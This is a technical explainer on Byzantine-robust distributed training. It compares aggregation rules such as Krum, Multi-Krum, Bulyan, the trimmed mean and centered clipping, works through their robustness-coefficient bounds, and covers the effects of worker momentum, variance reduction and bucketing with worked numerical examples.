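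### How a large error hides among many parameters

Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median reduce the difference between two updates to one number, their distance. If the honest values vary by about 1 in each of a million parameters, two honest updates typically lie about 1,400 apart, because the squared differences add up over the parameters. An update that equals the honest average everywhere except in one parameter, where it is wrong by 1,000, also lies about 1,400 from each honest update. Its distances therefore look normal, although an honest participant would almost never be off by more than 5 in any parameter.

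*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) named this problem and proved that the room for error grows at least like a root of $d$, the number of parameters. For ordinary (Euclidean) distance it is the square root, so a model with a billion parameters has about 30 times as much room as one with a million. Training may still converge, which is all that older definitions of resilience required. But a neural network's loss has many low points of unequal quality, and a persistent error in a few parameters can lead training to a bad one. An attack that used this leeway ranged from strong to fully effective on two standard image-recognition tasks.

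The coordinate-wise rules do not have this flaw, because they keep each parameter within the range of its honest values. Bulyan, which El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed as a remedy, applies a coordinate-wise filter after a distance-based one. In the version El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe, the server first selects the $m$ updates Multi-Krum would average. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the $m$ selected values and averages the $m - 2f$ values closest to it. With $n = 11$ and $f = 2$, the server selects seven updates and averages three values per parameter. The average can include a Byzantine value only if that value is at least as close to the median as some excluded honest value. This rules out an error of 1,000 where honest values differ by 1.

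Bulyan reduces the possible error in a single parameter from the length of the whole noise vector (1,000 in the example with a million parameters) to about one parameter's share of that length. El Mhamdi and colleagues reported that it converged as if only honest gradients had been used, provided the batches were somewhat larger. Calculating the distances still takes most of the computation, about $n^2 d$. Bulyan also needs many participants, since it requires $n \ge 4f + 3$. Tolerating two Byzantine participants takes at least eleven in all, so Bulyan cannot handle the seven-number example, where it would tolerate only one.

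### When the plain mean does better

Suppose the two Byzantine participants now both send 0.9, a value that one honest participant also sent. The sorted list is 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2. The table gives each rule's output for both rounds, with its distance from the honest average of 1.04 in brackets.

| Rule | Byzantine values 5 and 6 | Byzantine values 0.9 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.31 (1.27) | 1.00 (0.04) |
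| Median and geometric median | 1.10 (0.06) | 1.00 (0.04) |
| Trimmed mean | 1.10 (0.06) | 0.97 (0.07) |
| Krum | 1.00 (0.04) | 0.90 (0.14) |
| Multi-Krum, $m = 5$ | 1.04 (0.00) | 0.94 (0.10) |

The plain mean now ties with the median and beats everything else. Krum does worst because the three 0.9s, two of which are false, form the tightest cluster in the list. Each 0.9 scores 0.01, while each 1.0 scores 0.02.

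The plain mean's error depends on how far the false values are from the honest ones, and at 0.9 they are close enough to do little harm. The robust rules' error stays within a small multiple of the honest values' spread in both rounds. But these rules also discard some honest information, which matters most when the false values are harmless. In the second round, for example, the trimmed mean removes the honest 1.1 and 1.2 but keeps one false 0.9.

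Multi-Krum's second output, 0.94, is also well justified. If the participants who sent 1.1 and 1.2 had been the Byzantine ones, the honest average would have been exactly 0.94, and the plain mean would have been off by 0.06. The numbers alone are not enough to tell that case from the actual one. So when a robust rule does worse than the mean under a mild attack, that is no evidence that the rule is defective, and a good result for the mean under a mild attack does not show that it is safe.

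### The robustness coefficient

To compare rules over all possible attacks, Allouah and colleagues introduced $(f, \kappa)$-robustness. A rule $F$ has this property if, for any vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any group $S$ of $n - f$ of them,

$$\big\|F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S\big\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the group. The condition covers every group because any of them might be the honest one. The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest updates, so $\kappa$, the robustness coefficient, gives the worst squared error per unit of honest disagreement. In the seven-number example the spread is 0.0104. Krum's squared error in the second round is 0.0196, or 1.88 times as much. The plain mean has no finite $\kappa$.

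Allouah and colleagues proved that if honest participants send exact gradients, gradient descent with an $(f, \kappa)$-robust rule reaches a point where the squared gradient norm of the honest loss is at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that shrinks like $1/T$ with the number of rounds $T$. Halving the coefficient $\kappa$ therefore halves the bound on the error that remains after many rounds.

No rule can bring $\kappa$ below $f/(n - 2f)$. The proof uses two readings of the same list. Let $n - f$ participants send 0 and the other $f$ send 1. If the participants that sent 0 are the honest ones, the honest spread is zero, so the inequality forces the rule to return exactly 0. But the honest group might instead consist of $n - 2f$ of the zeros and all $f$ ones. Then the honest average is $f/(n-f)$ and the spread is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. The rule still returns 0, because the list is the same, and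 its squared error divided by the spread is

$$\frac{f^2/(n-f)^2}{f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2} = \frac{f}{n-2f} .$$

With seven participants and $f = 2$, the list has five zeros and two ones. In the second reading, the honest average is 0.4 and the spread is 0.24, so the squared error of 0.16 is two thirds of the spread.

Allouah and colleagues also derived upper bounds on $\kappa$ for the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning: MultiKrum and an Optimal Notion of Robustness* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) improved the bounds for Krum and gave bounds for Multi-Krum. Both groups define Krum with a sum over $n - f - 1$ neighbours instead of $n - f - 2$, which changes none of the outputs in the example. The last two columns of the table give the range in which $\kappa$ must lie for two system sizes.

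| Rule | Proven upper bound on $\kappa$ | $n=7$, $f=2$ | $n=100$, $f=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | none below $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | at least 0.67 | at least 0.13 |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\big)$ | 0.67 to 6.67 | 0.13 to 0.84 |
| Median, geometric median | $4\big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\big)^2$ | 1.5 to 11.1 | 1.2 to 5.1 |
| Krum, 2023 bound | $6\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | up to 10 | up to 6.8 |
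| Krum, 2026 bounds | $(\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 1.5 to 9.7 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=n-f$ | $\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\Big(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\Big)^2$ | 2.7 to 7.1 | 0.5 to 2.6 |

For seven participants, the ranges overlap too much to rank the rules clearly. With 100 participants, ten of them Byzantine, even the worst value in the trimmed mean's range is better than the best value in the ranges for the median, the geometric median and Krum. This is because the trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks along with $f/n$, while the median's stays near 1 or above however small $f/n$ becomes. As in the example of the two groups at $-1$ and $+1$, one Byzantine vote tips the median to one side when the honest updates split almost evenly. Allouah and colleagues showed that nearest neighbor mixing, a preprocessing step that averages each update with its neighbours,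 makes the other rules' coefficients shrink with $f/n$ too.

None of these coefficients depends on the number of parameters, but the same distance-based rules leave more room for error as models grow. Both are true because $\kappa$ compares total squared error with total spread. A model with a million parameters has a million times the spread of one parameter, and the definition allows all the error to fall on a single parameter. A low $\kappa$ therefore does not rule out the concentrated error that Bulyan is meant to prevent.

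How spread is measured also matters. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) compares the distance between a rule's output and the honest average with the honest updates' average distance from that same average, without squaring either. Under this stricter test, the proven coefficient for the coordinate-wise median grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, while the coefficient for the geometric median does not grow with $d$. For a million parameters, $\sqrt{d}$ is 1,000. Squared distances can be added up parameter by parameter, but plain distances cannot. The median's coefficient is an upper bound, so its growth shows that the proven guarantee weakens with model size, not that the median itself does.

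### The smallest coefficient that is true

A rule that is $(f, 10)$-robust is also $(f, 20)$-robust, so a large published $\kappa$ may be due more to a loose proof than to a weak rule. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define $\kappa^*$, the smallest coefficient for which the inequality holds. A proof of robustness gives an upper bound on $\kappa^*$, and any specific list of updates gives a lower bound.

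Their upper bound for Krum comes from a small change to the older proof. Both proofs bound the distance from Krum's choice to the honest average by going through a third point, a neighbour that is also honest, and then have to divide the squared distance between the two legs. The older proof weights them equally and gets 6. Bareilles and colleagues leave the weight $\alpha$ open, so the constant becomes

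$$2(1+\alpha) + \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big),$$

which is 6 at $\alpha = 1$ and falls to its minimum, $(\sqrt2 + 1)^2 \approx 5.83$, at $\alpha = 1/\sqrt2$. For seven participants this lowers the bound from 10 to 9.71.

The lower limit comes from a case where three participants send 1 and four send 0, and the honest ones are the three that send 1 and two of those that send 0. The honest average is 0.6 and the spread is 0.24. Krum returns 0, with a squared error of 0.36, so $\kappa^*$ is at least 1.5. The median and the geometric median also return the majority's value, so the table gives them the same lower limit. For Krum, the second round of the seven-number example raises the limit to 1.88.

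Bareilles and colleagues conclude that several bounds that researchers had thought tight are loose. Allouah and colleagues had called their analysis tight, but their detailed statement claimed this only up to constant factors and for Byzantine shares clearly below one half. The new bounds are consistent with that weaker claim but show that the constants could be improved. For Krum with seven participants, the best constant is known only to lie between 1.88 and 9.71. Bareilles and colleagues leave $\kappa^*$ open for the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median.

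Practitioners tend to prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, so the result for Multi-Krum matters more to them. Bareilles and colleagues describe their proof as the first that Multi-Krum is robust, which is true of this kind of robustness. In 2019, El-Mhamdi (also an author of the new paper) and Guerraoui proved for $m \le n - f - 2$ that its average output points in roughly the right direction if the honest updates are identically distributed with little noise. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved an adapted version robust under a criterion that measures the error against the largest distance between two honest updates. The new theorem holds for any updates and any $f < n/2$.

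The upper bound on Multi-Krum's coefficient falls as $m$ grows. With few Byzantine participants, averaging starts to improve the bound once $m$ exceeds about 17 percent of $n$, and the best choice is $m = n - f$. This agrees with what practitioners have seen but does not prove that Multi-Krum always beats Krum. With seven participants, Multi-Krum's coefficient may be anywhere from 2.67 to 7.13, and Krum's could be lower. The lower limit comes from an example with two participants at $-1$, three at 0 and two just under 1. The last two score slightly better than the two at $-1$, so Multi-Krum averages them with the zeros and returns 0.4. If the last two are Byzantine, the honest average is $-0.4$, and the squared error is 2.67 times the spread.

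The published bound also seems too pessimistic for large systems. As the Byzantine share shrinks, the bound tends to 1, while the lower limit tends to 0. When $m = n - f$, the paper's lemmas imply a tighter bound than its theorem states. The selected group and the honest group then have the same size, and each contains at most $f$ members that the other lacks. The honest updates' deviations from their average sum to zero, so the sum over the honest updates that Multi-Krum selects is the negative of the sum over the few it leaves out. The honest part of the squared error is therefore at most $f/(n-f)$ times the spread, whereas the published proof has the whole spread as the limit. The rest of the proof still holds, and for 100 participants with $f = 10$ the bound drops from 2.62 to 0.90. For small Byzantine shares, the new bound is about $5.8\,f/n$, close to the trimmed mean's $6\,f/n$.

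### What speaks for each rule

The trimmed mean is a good default for a system with a server and a credible value of $f$. It has the lowest proven coefficient, needs only $n > 2f$, limits the error in every parameter, and splits easily across machines. The median has weaker guarantees but does not take $f$ as an input, which matters a lot when nobody knows how many participants might be bad. The geometric median doesn't need $f$ either. It preserves each update's direction, and its guarantee holds under the stricter, unsquared test, but it takes repeated passes over all the updates and allows errors concentrated in a few parameters.

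Krum is hard to recommend because Multi-Krum computes the same distances and discards fewer updates. Krum's one distinctive advantage is that it always outputs an update some participant sent, so it never produces a vector like the all-zero median of three sparse updates. Multi-Krum suits clusters where faults are rare and speed matters, such as the data centre that sets $f$ to one worker in a hundred. It rejects an extremely large gradient from a faulty chip because the gradient scores poorly, and training runs almost as fast as with plain averaging.

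Bulyan suits large models that face a capable attacker. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui argued that weaker rules may be enough against less capable attackers, because finding the most harmful update that still passes a distance-based rule takes heavy computation. They estimated about $10^{20}$ operations per training step for 100 workers and a billion parameters. That was a serious barrier in 2019. A current data-centre GPU performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, so a thousand of them would need less than two minutes per step, and an attacker may do a lot of harm with a cruder update that takes far less computation. Rules that also use earlier rounds, such as centered clipping, do not fit this comparison because their error depends on how good the previous estimate was.

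If at most two may be Byzantine, the twelve hospitals can use any of these rules, including Bulyan, which needs at least eleven hospitals. The proven upper bound on the coefficient is 1.9 for the trimmed mean, 3.7 for Multi-Krum, 6.3 for the median and 7.3 for Krum. The trimmed mean would average eight of the twelve values for every parameter, and the hospitals would have to check separately that it does not erase the contribution of the one hospital that sees a rare fracture. If the shared labelling software raises $f$ to 4, the hospitals can no longer use Bulyan, which would need nineteen. The trimmed mean would still run, with a bound of 12, but that does not help a group at its breakdown point.

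## Reducing the random noise in honest updates

The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ limits how far a rule's output can be from the honest average in one round, but errors can add up over thousands of rounds of training. Suppose the loss is flat in one parameter, so its true gradient is zero, and the rule's output is off by 0.1 in each of 10,000 rounds. With a step size of 0.01, each round moves the parameter by 0.001. The parameter ends up roughly 0.1 from where it started if the errors are positive or negative at random, but 10 away if they all have the same sign.

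An error of 0.1 is hard to notice when honest updates vary by 1 from batch to batch, so an attacker can add a small bias in every round without being detected. Attacks published in 2019 exploited this weakness to defeat the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

Noise can produce a steady error even without an attacker. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give the example of a lopsided distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26. If gradient noise has this shape, the median falls short by 0.24 in every round, however many participants there are. They also trained a digit classifier on 16 honest workers with shuffled data, a batch size of one, and half as many images of each digit as of the one before. With the median, the geometric median and Krum, accuracy never rose above 75 percent because the model learned only the two most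 common digits, which made up 75 percent of the data. The trimmed mean did not have this limit.

### The limit for rules that forget who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that an algorithm can never remove this error if shuffling the updates within each round, with a different shuffle each time, doesn't change its output. All the rules compared so far have this property.

The proof compares two situations that look alike, each with 100 participants and a single parameter $\theta$. In the first, everyone is honest, and each participant's gradient estimate is $\theta - 5$ with probability 0.04 and $\theta$ otherwise, so the true gradient is $\theta - 0.2$ and the best parameter is 0.2. In the second, the honest participants always send $\theta$, and the best parameter is 0. Up to 24 participants are Byzantine, and in each round some of them send $\theta - 5$, as many as chance would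 have produced in the first situation. That is four per round on average, and the chance of needing more than 24 in a given round is less than one in a trillion. An algorithm that ignores who sent what receives the same lists in both situations, so its answer is at least 0.1 away from one of the two best parameters.

In general, if a share $\delta = f/n$ of the participants is Byzantine and the loss has curvature at least $\mu$, the expected excess loss is at least of the order

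$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

even after infinitely many rounds. The flatter the loss, the larger the error. Larger batches reduce it because they reduce $\sigma^2$, but the error never disappears while noise remains.

The server can tell the two situations apart over many rounds, but only if it knows which participant sent each update. After 100 rounds, about 98 of the 100 participants will have sent $\theta - 5$ at least once in the first situation, whereas at least 76 never will in the second. Many training systems keep a running average of the combined update on the server, but this does not get around the bound, because shuffling the updates would not change the average.

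Avoiding the lower bound by using memory also depends on the usual assumption that the same participants stay Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different group can misbehave in each round, the bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory.

### Averaging each worker's gradients over time

The simplest way to use the past is to have every worker average its own gradients before sending anything. In round $t$, worker $i$ computes a gradient estimate $g_i^t$ and sends

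$$m_i^t = \beta\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_i^t, \qquad m_i^0 = 0,$$

where the momentum coefficient $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The server applies its aggregation rule to these momentum vectors instead of the gradients. This is worker momentum. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault found in experiments published in 2021 that it helps several robust rules, and Karimireddy and colleagues independently proved why.

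Written out, the momentum is a weighted sum of all past gradients, in which the gradient from $k$ rounds ago has weight $(1-\beta)\beta^k$. The noise in different rounds is independent, so its variance in the sum is

$$\sigma^2 \sum_{k \ge 0} (1-\beta)^2 \beta^{2k} = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2 .$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this variance is $1/19$ of $\sigma^2$, as if each worker had used a batch 19 times as large. With $\beta = 0.99$, it is $1/199$ of $\sigma^2$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) proves a bound of this kind on the spread of honest momentums, in which the part due to noise shrinks by the same factor but the part due to differences in the workers' data remains.

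Momentum does not shrink a steady bias, because averaging a constant leaves it unchanged. Suppose honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 and a faulty machine's gradients are always 1 below the honest mean. In any one round, about one honest gradient in six is at least as low, so the faulty one looks ordinary. With $\beta = 0.99$, honest momentums have a standard deviation of only 0.07, so the faulty machine's momentum is 14 standard deviations from the mean. A Byzantine worker can ignore the momentum formula and send something else, but to pass as honest it must stay within a much narrower range than before, so it can do less harm.

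Momentum includes old gradients computed at old parameters, so as $\beta$ grows, the average honest momentum lags further behind the current gradient. The proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* balances this lag against the benefit of a larger $\beta$, which brings the honest momentums closer together. The loss alone may not fall steadily, so the proof tracks the loss plus the squared distance between the average honest momentum and the true gradient. For a step size $\gamma$ and a loss whose gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, the theorem sets $\beta = \sqrt{1 - 24\gamma L}$. Smaller steps allow more averaging because the parameters move less while the old gradients are still in use. With identically distributed data, training then reaches any desired accuracy for any $f < n/2$ under several standard rules, including the trimmed mean and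 both medians.

Momentum also prolongs the effect of an occasional fault. If a defective chip once gives a worker a gradient 1,000 times the normal size, then with $\beta = 0.99$ the worker sends a momentum about 10 times too large, and the error takes roughly 230 rounds to fall to normal size. A server that relies on worker momentum should therefore count as faulty any machine that has failed in the last few hundred rounds, or have each worker check its gradient before adding it to the average.

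Experiments support combining momentum with a robust rule. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* reports 1,512 experiments, each repeated five times, on three image-classification tasks. In the main comparison, five of 15 participants were Byzantine on handwritten digits, and five of 25 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With $\beta = 0.99$, robust rules came close to attack-free accuracy under all four attacks. Without momentum ($\beta = 0$), some of the same rules did much worse. Momentum did not help a rule that was not robust to begin with, which failed equally badly on CIFAR-10 with or without it.

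Double momentum is a variant that runs the averaging twice. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) proves that it has about half the variance of single momentum when each new gradient gets a small weight.

### Clipping around a reference point

Smaller noise also makes a different kind of aggregation rule possible. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed centered clipping, which starts from a guess $v$ at the honest average and limits how far each update can pull the result away from it. Given a radius $\tau$, the server computes

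$$v \;\leftarrow\; v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\Big),$$

and may repeat the step. Updates within the radius count in full, as in a plain average. The server shortens the others to length $\tau$, so one Byzantine participant can shift the result by at most $\tau/n$ per step.

In the seven-number example, the honest values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the Byzantine values are 5 and 6. With $\tau = 0.2$ and a starting point of $v = 1$, one step gives 1.09, close to the honest average of 1.04. If the server starts from $v = 0$, it shortens all seven updates to 0.2, so one step gives only 0.2 and it takes five steps to reach 0.99.

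By default, the server starts from the previous round's output and takes a single step. Worker momentum makes that output a reasonable guess, since with $\beta = 0.99$ the average honest momentum moves only 1 percent of the way towards the newest gradients each round. Centered clipping also needs worker momentum because the previous output does not record which worker sent which update, so the lower bound for shuffled updates still applies. When Karimireddy and colleagues tested centered clipping without momentum, it lost accuracy along with the other rules.

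The guarantee has two parts. If $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates and $\bar{x}$ is the honest average, then after $l$ steps

$$\mathbb{E}\|v_l - \bar{x}\|^2 \le (9.7\,\delta)^l \cdot 3\,\mathbb{E}\|v_0 - \bar{x}\|^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2 .$$

The starting error shrinks with every step only if the Byzantine share is below about 10 percent, far short of the one half that the median allows. At 5 percent, the second term is $200\rho^2$, which is too loose to be much use to an operator. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants.

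The right radius is hard to set because in theory it depends on the variance of the honest updates, which the server does not know. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that an infinite radius gives the plain average and a zero radius returns the starting point. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) instead describes the small-radius limit as the geometric median. The two descriptions are consistent because, with a tiny radius, the result barely moves in a few steps but approaches the geometric median after very many.

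*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) shows that no fixed clipping radius $\tau$ gives a finite $\kappa$. If every honest participant sends 0 and the Byzantine ones send $\tau/2$, the server clips nothing and returns a nonzero value, even though the honest participants agree perfectly. The error is at most a fraction of $\tau$, so it is harmless if $\tau$ shrinks along with the honest spread. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore multiplied $\tau$ by $1-\beta$ when using the momentum formula above. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* instead proposes a related rule that adjusts its threshold based on the updates it receives.

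Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine in most tests and eleven in one. Momentum generally helped every rule, and centered clipping did best in almost all cases. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* found centered clipping less dependable. Raising $\beta$ to 0.99 protected it against one attack but sharply lowered its accuracy when the Byzantine participants used false labels, although $\beta = 0.9$ could work well. An operator who changes $\beta$ should therefore expect to retest the clipping radius.

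In return, the server can process each update as it arrives, without comparing it with the others. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) shows that a robust rule cannot work this way without side information, such as a reference point and a radius. The median and Krum need neither, but they can run only once the whole list of updates is available.

### How momentum changes the final error

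Ruan and colleagues compared robust SGD with and without worker momentum for any rule with coefficient $\kappa$. Let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Leaving out constants, and setting $B = 0$ for simplicity, their bounds on the average squared gradient after $T$ rounds are

$$\text{without momentum:}\quad \frac{\Delta_0 + \sigma^2}{\sqrt{T}} + \kappa\sigma^2 + \kappa G^2,$$

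$$\text{with momentum:}\quad \frac{\Delta_0 + (1+\kappa)\sigma^2}{\sqrt{T}} + \kappa G^2 .$$

Momentum moves $\kappa\sigma^2$ out of the permanent error and into the part that shrinks with $\sqrt{T}$. That part shrinks no faster than before, and the error from differences in the participants' data, $\kappa G^2$, remains. If $B$ is not zero, both permanent errors grow by a factor of $1/(1-\kappa B^2)$, so the theorems require $\kappa B^2 < 1$.

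The theorem sets $\beta = 1 - 32\gamma L$, with a step size $\gamma$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. At the largest step size allowed, $\beta$ is 0.99 for 10,000 rounds and 0.999 for a million. The noise left in the honest momentums is then about $\sigma^2/(2\sqrt{T})$, which tends to zero as $T$ grows.

Ruan and colleagues also proved that the permanent errors in both bounds are the right size. For the noise term, suppose two honest workers have true gradient $\mu\theta$, and each independently adds $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability. Half the time the signs match, so the spread is zero and the rule must return the workers' exact average. The other half, the spread is $\sigma^2$, and a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ may be off by $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma$. If this error always has the same sign, the rule is off by $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma/2$ on average.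 Training settles where the true gradient cancels this bias, so the squared gradient ends at $\kappa\sigma^2/4$ instead of zero. With $\kappa = 0.16$ and $\sigma = 1$, that is 0.04.

This proof uses an artificial rule whose error is as large as $\kappa$ permits. It therefore shows that no better bound holds for all rules with a given $\kappa$, but a particular rule such as the median may do better. The older lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues applies to every rule that ignores who sent each update, but it is proportional to $f/n$, which can be much smaller than $\kappa$.

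Neither lower bound shows whether momentum could make training faster. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* that, for methods built on robust aggregation rules, the number of gradients needed grows at least in proportion to $\kappa\sigma^2$ and to the inverse square of the target squared gradient norm. This matches the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate. So the noise no longer limits the final accuracy, but it still makes training longer. The convergence bound of Karimireddy and colleagues depends on $1/n + \delta$, which is 0.11 with 100 workers when ten are Byzantine and 0.01 when none are. By this estimate, reaching the same accuracy would take about eleven times as many rounds, leaving constants aside.

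### Tests with noise and data difference separated

Ruan and colleagues tested their theory with 17 workers and four aggregation rules: Krum (in its Multi-Krum form), the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, varying the batch size and how unevenly the digits were spread across the workers. For comparison, they ran SGD with momentum using the plain average of the honest workers' updates.

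| Digits test, nobody Byzantine | Without momentum | With momentum ($\beta = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar data, batch of 1, 30,000 rounds | much worse than the honest average | about equal to it |
| Very different data, batch of 64, 15,000 rounds | clearly worse | clearly worse, by about the same amount |

Momentum nearly closes the gap with a batch of one image, where noise is large, as the theory predicts. It makes almost no difference with a batch of 64 and very different data across participants, because noise is then small. In the first case, momentum worked even at a much weaker setting than the theorem would call for, which is $\beta \approx 0.994$ at the largest step size in a run of 30,000 rounds.

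Ruan and colleagues then combined small batches with uneven data and made four of the 17 workers Byzantine, using three kinds of attack. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network, batches of four images and 50,000 rounds. Momentum improved the results in every case, with and without an attack, but a gap to the honest average remained. The CIFAR-10 comparison slightly favours momentum, because they reported the best run from five step sizes without momentum, and from five step sizes and five values of $\beta$ with it. The digits test used one fixed value of $\beta$, so it does not have this problem.

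### Variance reduction

Momentum averages the noise in past gradients, whereas variance reduction is meant to cancel it. A worker computes the gradient of the same batch at the new and old parameters, and adds the difference to a running estimate of the gradient. When the parameters barely change, the two gradients have nearly the same error, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of it. The noise therefore shrinks as training converges.

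Karimireddy and colleagues showed that adding such a correction to worker momentum improves the rate from $T^{-1/2}$ to $T^{-2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that means 0.0001 instead of 0.001 after a million rounds. This is consistent with the limit that Shi and colleagues found because the faster rate requires an extra assumption, that the gradient of each example changes smoothly as the parameters move. Every round also takes two gradient computations instead of one.

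Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, proposed a method in which all workers occasionally compute the exact gradient over their whole dataset and otherwise send an estimate of how the gradient has changed since the previous round. The server picks the exact rounds at random. If their probability is the batch size divided by the number of local examples, the exact gradients require no more computation on average than the ordinary batches. A hospital with 10,000 X-rays and batches of 32 would then go through all its images about once every 312 rounds. An earlier method, Byrd-SAGA, stores one gradient for each local example, which for 10,000 X-rays would take 40 gigabytes even if the model had only a million parameters.

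Gorbunov and colleagues tested their method on a simple classification problem with four honest workers and one Byzantine one, all holding the same data. The server averaged updates in pairs and then took the median. The error kept falling by a roughly constant factor per round under every attack they tried, and no method they compared it with did as well. But the problem was small and convex, and identical data is the most favourable case. When honest workers' data differs, their bound for neural-network-like losses multiplies the resulting error by the average number of rounds between exact gradients, which is 312 for the hospital. Random changes to the training images, such as cropping or rotating them, also make the gradient noisy even when it is computed over every image.

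## Allowing for honest participants whose data differ

Suppose eleven of the twelve hospitals treat mostly adults and the twelfth treats children. Growing bones have gaps near their ends that can look like fractures, so the children's hospital sends a gradient that differs from the others' in much the same direction every round. A hospital whose software mislabels certain X-rays could send the same gradients. The server cannot determine from the updates alone which kind of hospital sent them.

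Worker momentum does not help when honest participants' data differ, because it averages out only the noise. It makes an honest hospital with unusual patients stand out more, just as it does a faulty machine with a steady bias.

### How much error remains

In full, the guarantee that Allouah and colleagues give for workers that send exact gradients is as follows. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the gradient of the honest loss can change, let the step size be $1/L$, and let $\Delta_0$ be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. With any $(f, \kappa)$-robust rule, the model $\hat\theta$ that the server returns after $T$ rounds satisfies

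$$\big\|\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta)\big\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\Delta_0}{T}.$$

The proof starts from a single round. If $R_t$ is the rule's output in round $t$, the limit on the gradient's rate of change implies

$$\big\|\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t)\big\|^2 \le \big\|R_t - \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t)\big\|^2 + 2L\big(L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t) - L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_{t+1})\big).$$

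The first term on the right is the rule's squared error, which is at most $\kappa G^2$. The second is proportional to the fall in loss during the round, and over the whole run these falls add up to at most $\Delta_0$. The average squared gradient over all rounds is therefore at most $\kappa G^2 + 2L\Delta_0/T$.

The larger constants come from choosing which model to return. The server cannot observe the honest gradient, so it returns the model at which $R_t$ was shortest. The published proof treats the length of $R_t$ as the length of the honest gradient, which is a mistake, because the rule's error can shorten $R_t$ by canceling part of the gradient. For example, with the loss $\theta^2/2$ and $\kappa G^2 = 1$, errors of size 1 can make $R_t$ equal to 1.9 at a starting point of 2.9, then keep its length at 2 in every later round as the model alternates between 1 and $-1$. The server then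 returns the starting point, where the squared gradient is 8.4. Accounting for the rule's error raises the constant from 4 to 9 for long runs. A server that returns the model from a randomly chosen round avoids the problem, since the average bound of $\kappa G^2 + 2L\Delta_0/T$ then applies in expectation. The final error is proportional to $\kappa G^2$ in either case.

The practical effect depends on whether $\kappa$ shrinks as the Byzantine share does. In the earlier example with 50 honest participants at $-1$ and 50 at $+1$, one Byzantine participant tips the median to one side. Suppose the two groups' losses differ only in where they are lowest, and the Byzantine participant copies the same group in every round of training. With the median, the model ends at that group's best parameter, where the squared honest gradient is $G^2$. This would still happen with a million honest participants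 split the same way. With the trimmed mean, the squared gradient ends at about $G^2/10{,}000$ and would fall further as more participants joined.

The geometric median and Krum share the median's weakness, while the trimmed mean's coefficient is already of the best possible order, $f/n$. Two methods are meant to fix the other rules by averaging some updates together before the rule is applied.

### Averaging random groups

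Karimireddy and colleagues proposed the first of these methods, bucketing, in 2020. In each round the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups ("buckets") of size $s$, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. The averages lie closer together than the original updates because unusual participants usually share a group with ordinary ones.

Bucketing reduces the spread only on average over the random shuffles. If four of eight honest participants send $-1$ and the other four send $+1$, the spread is 1. When the server pairs them at random, the spread of the four pair averages is $3/7$ on average. But in 3 shuffles out of 35, every participant is paired with one that sent the same number, and the spread stays at 1. A run of 800 rounds would contain about 69 such rounds. Byzantine participants don't need to know which rounds these are, because they can attack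 in every round and do the most harm in these. Allouah and colleagues show that no group size avoids this problem, even when every participant is honest.

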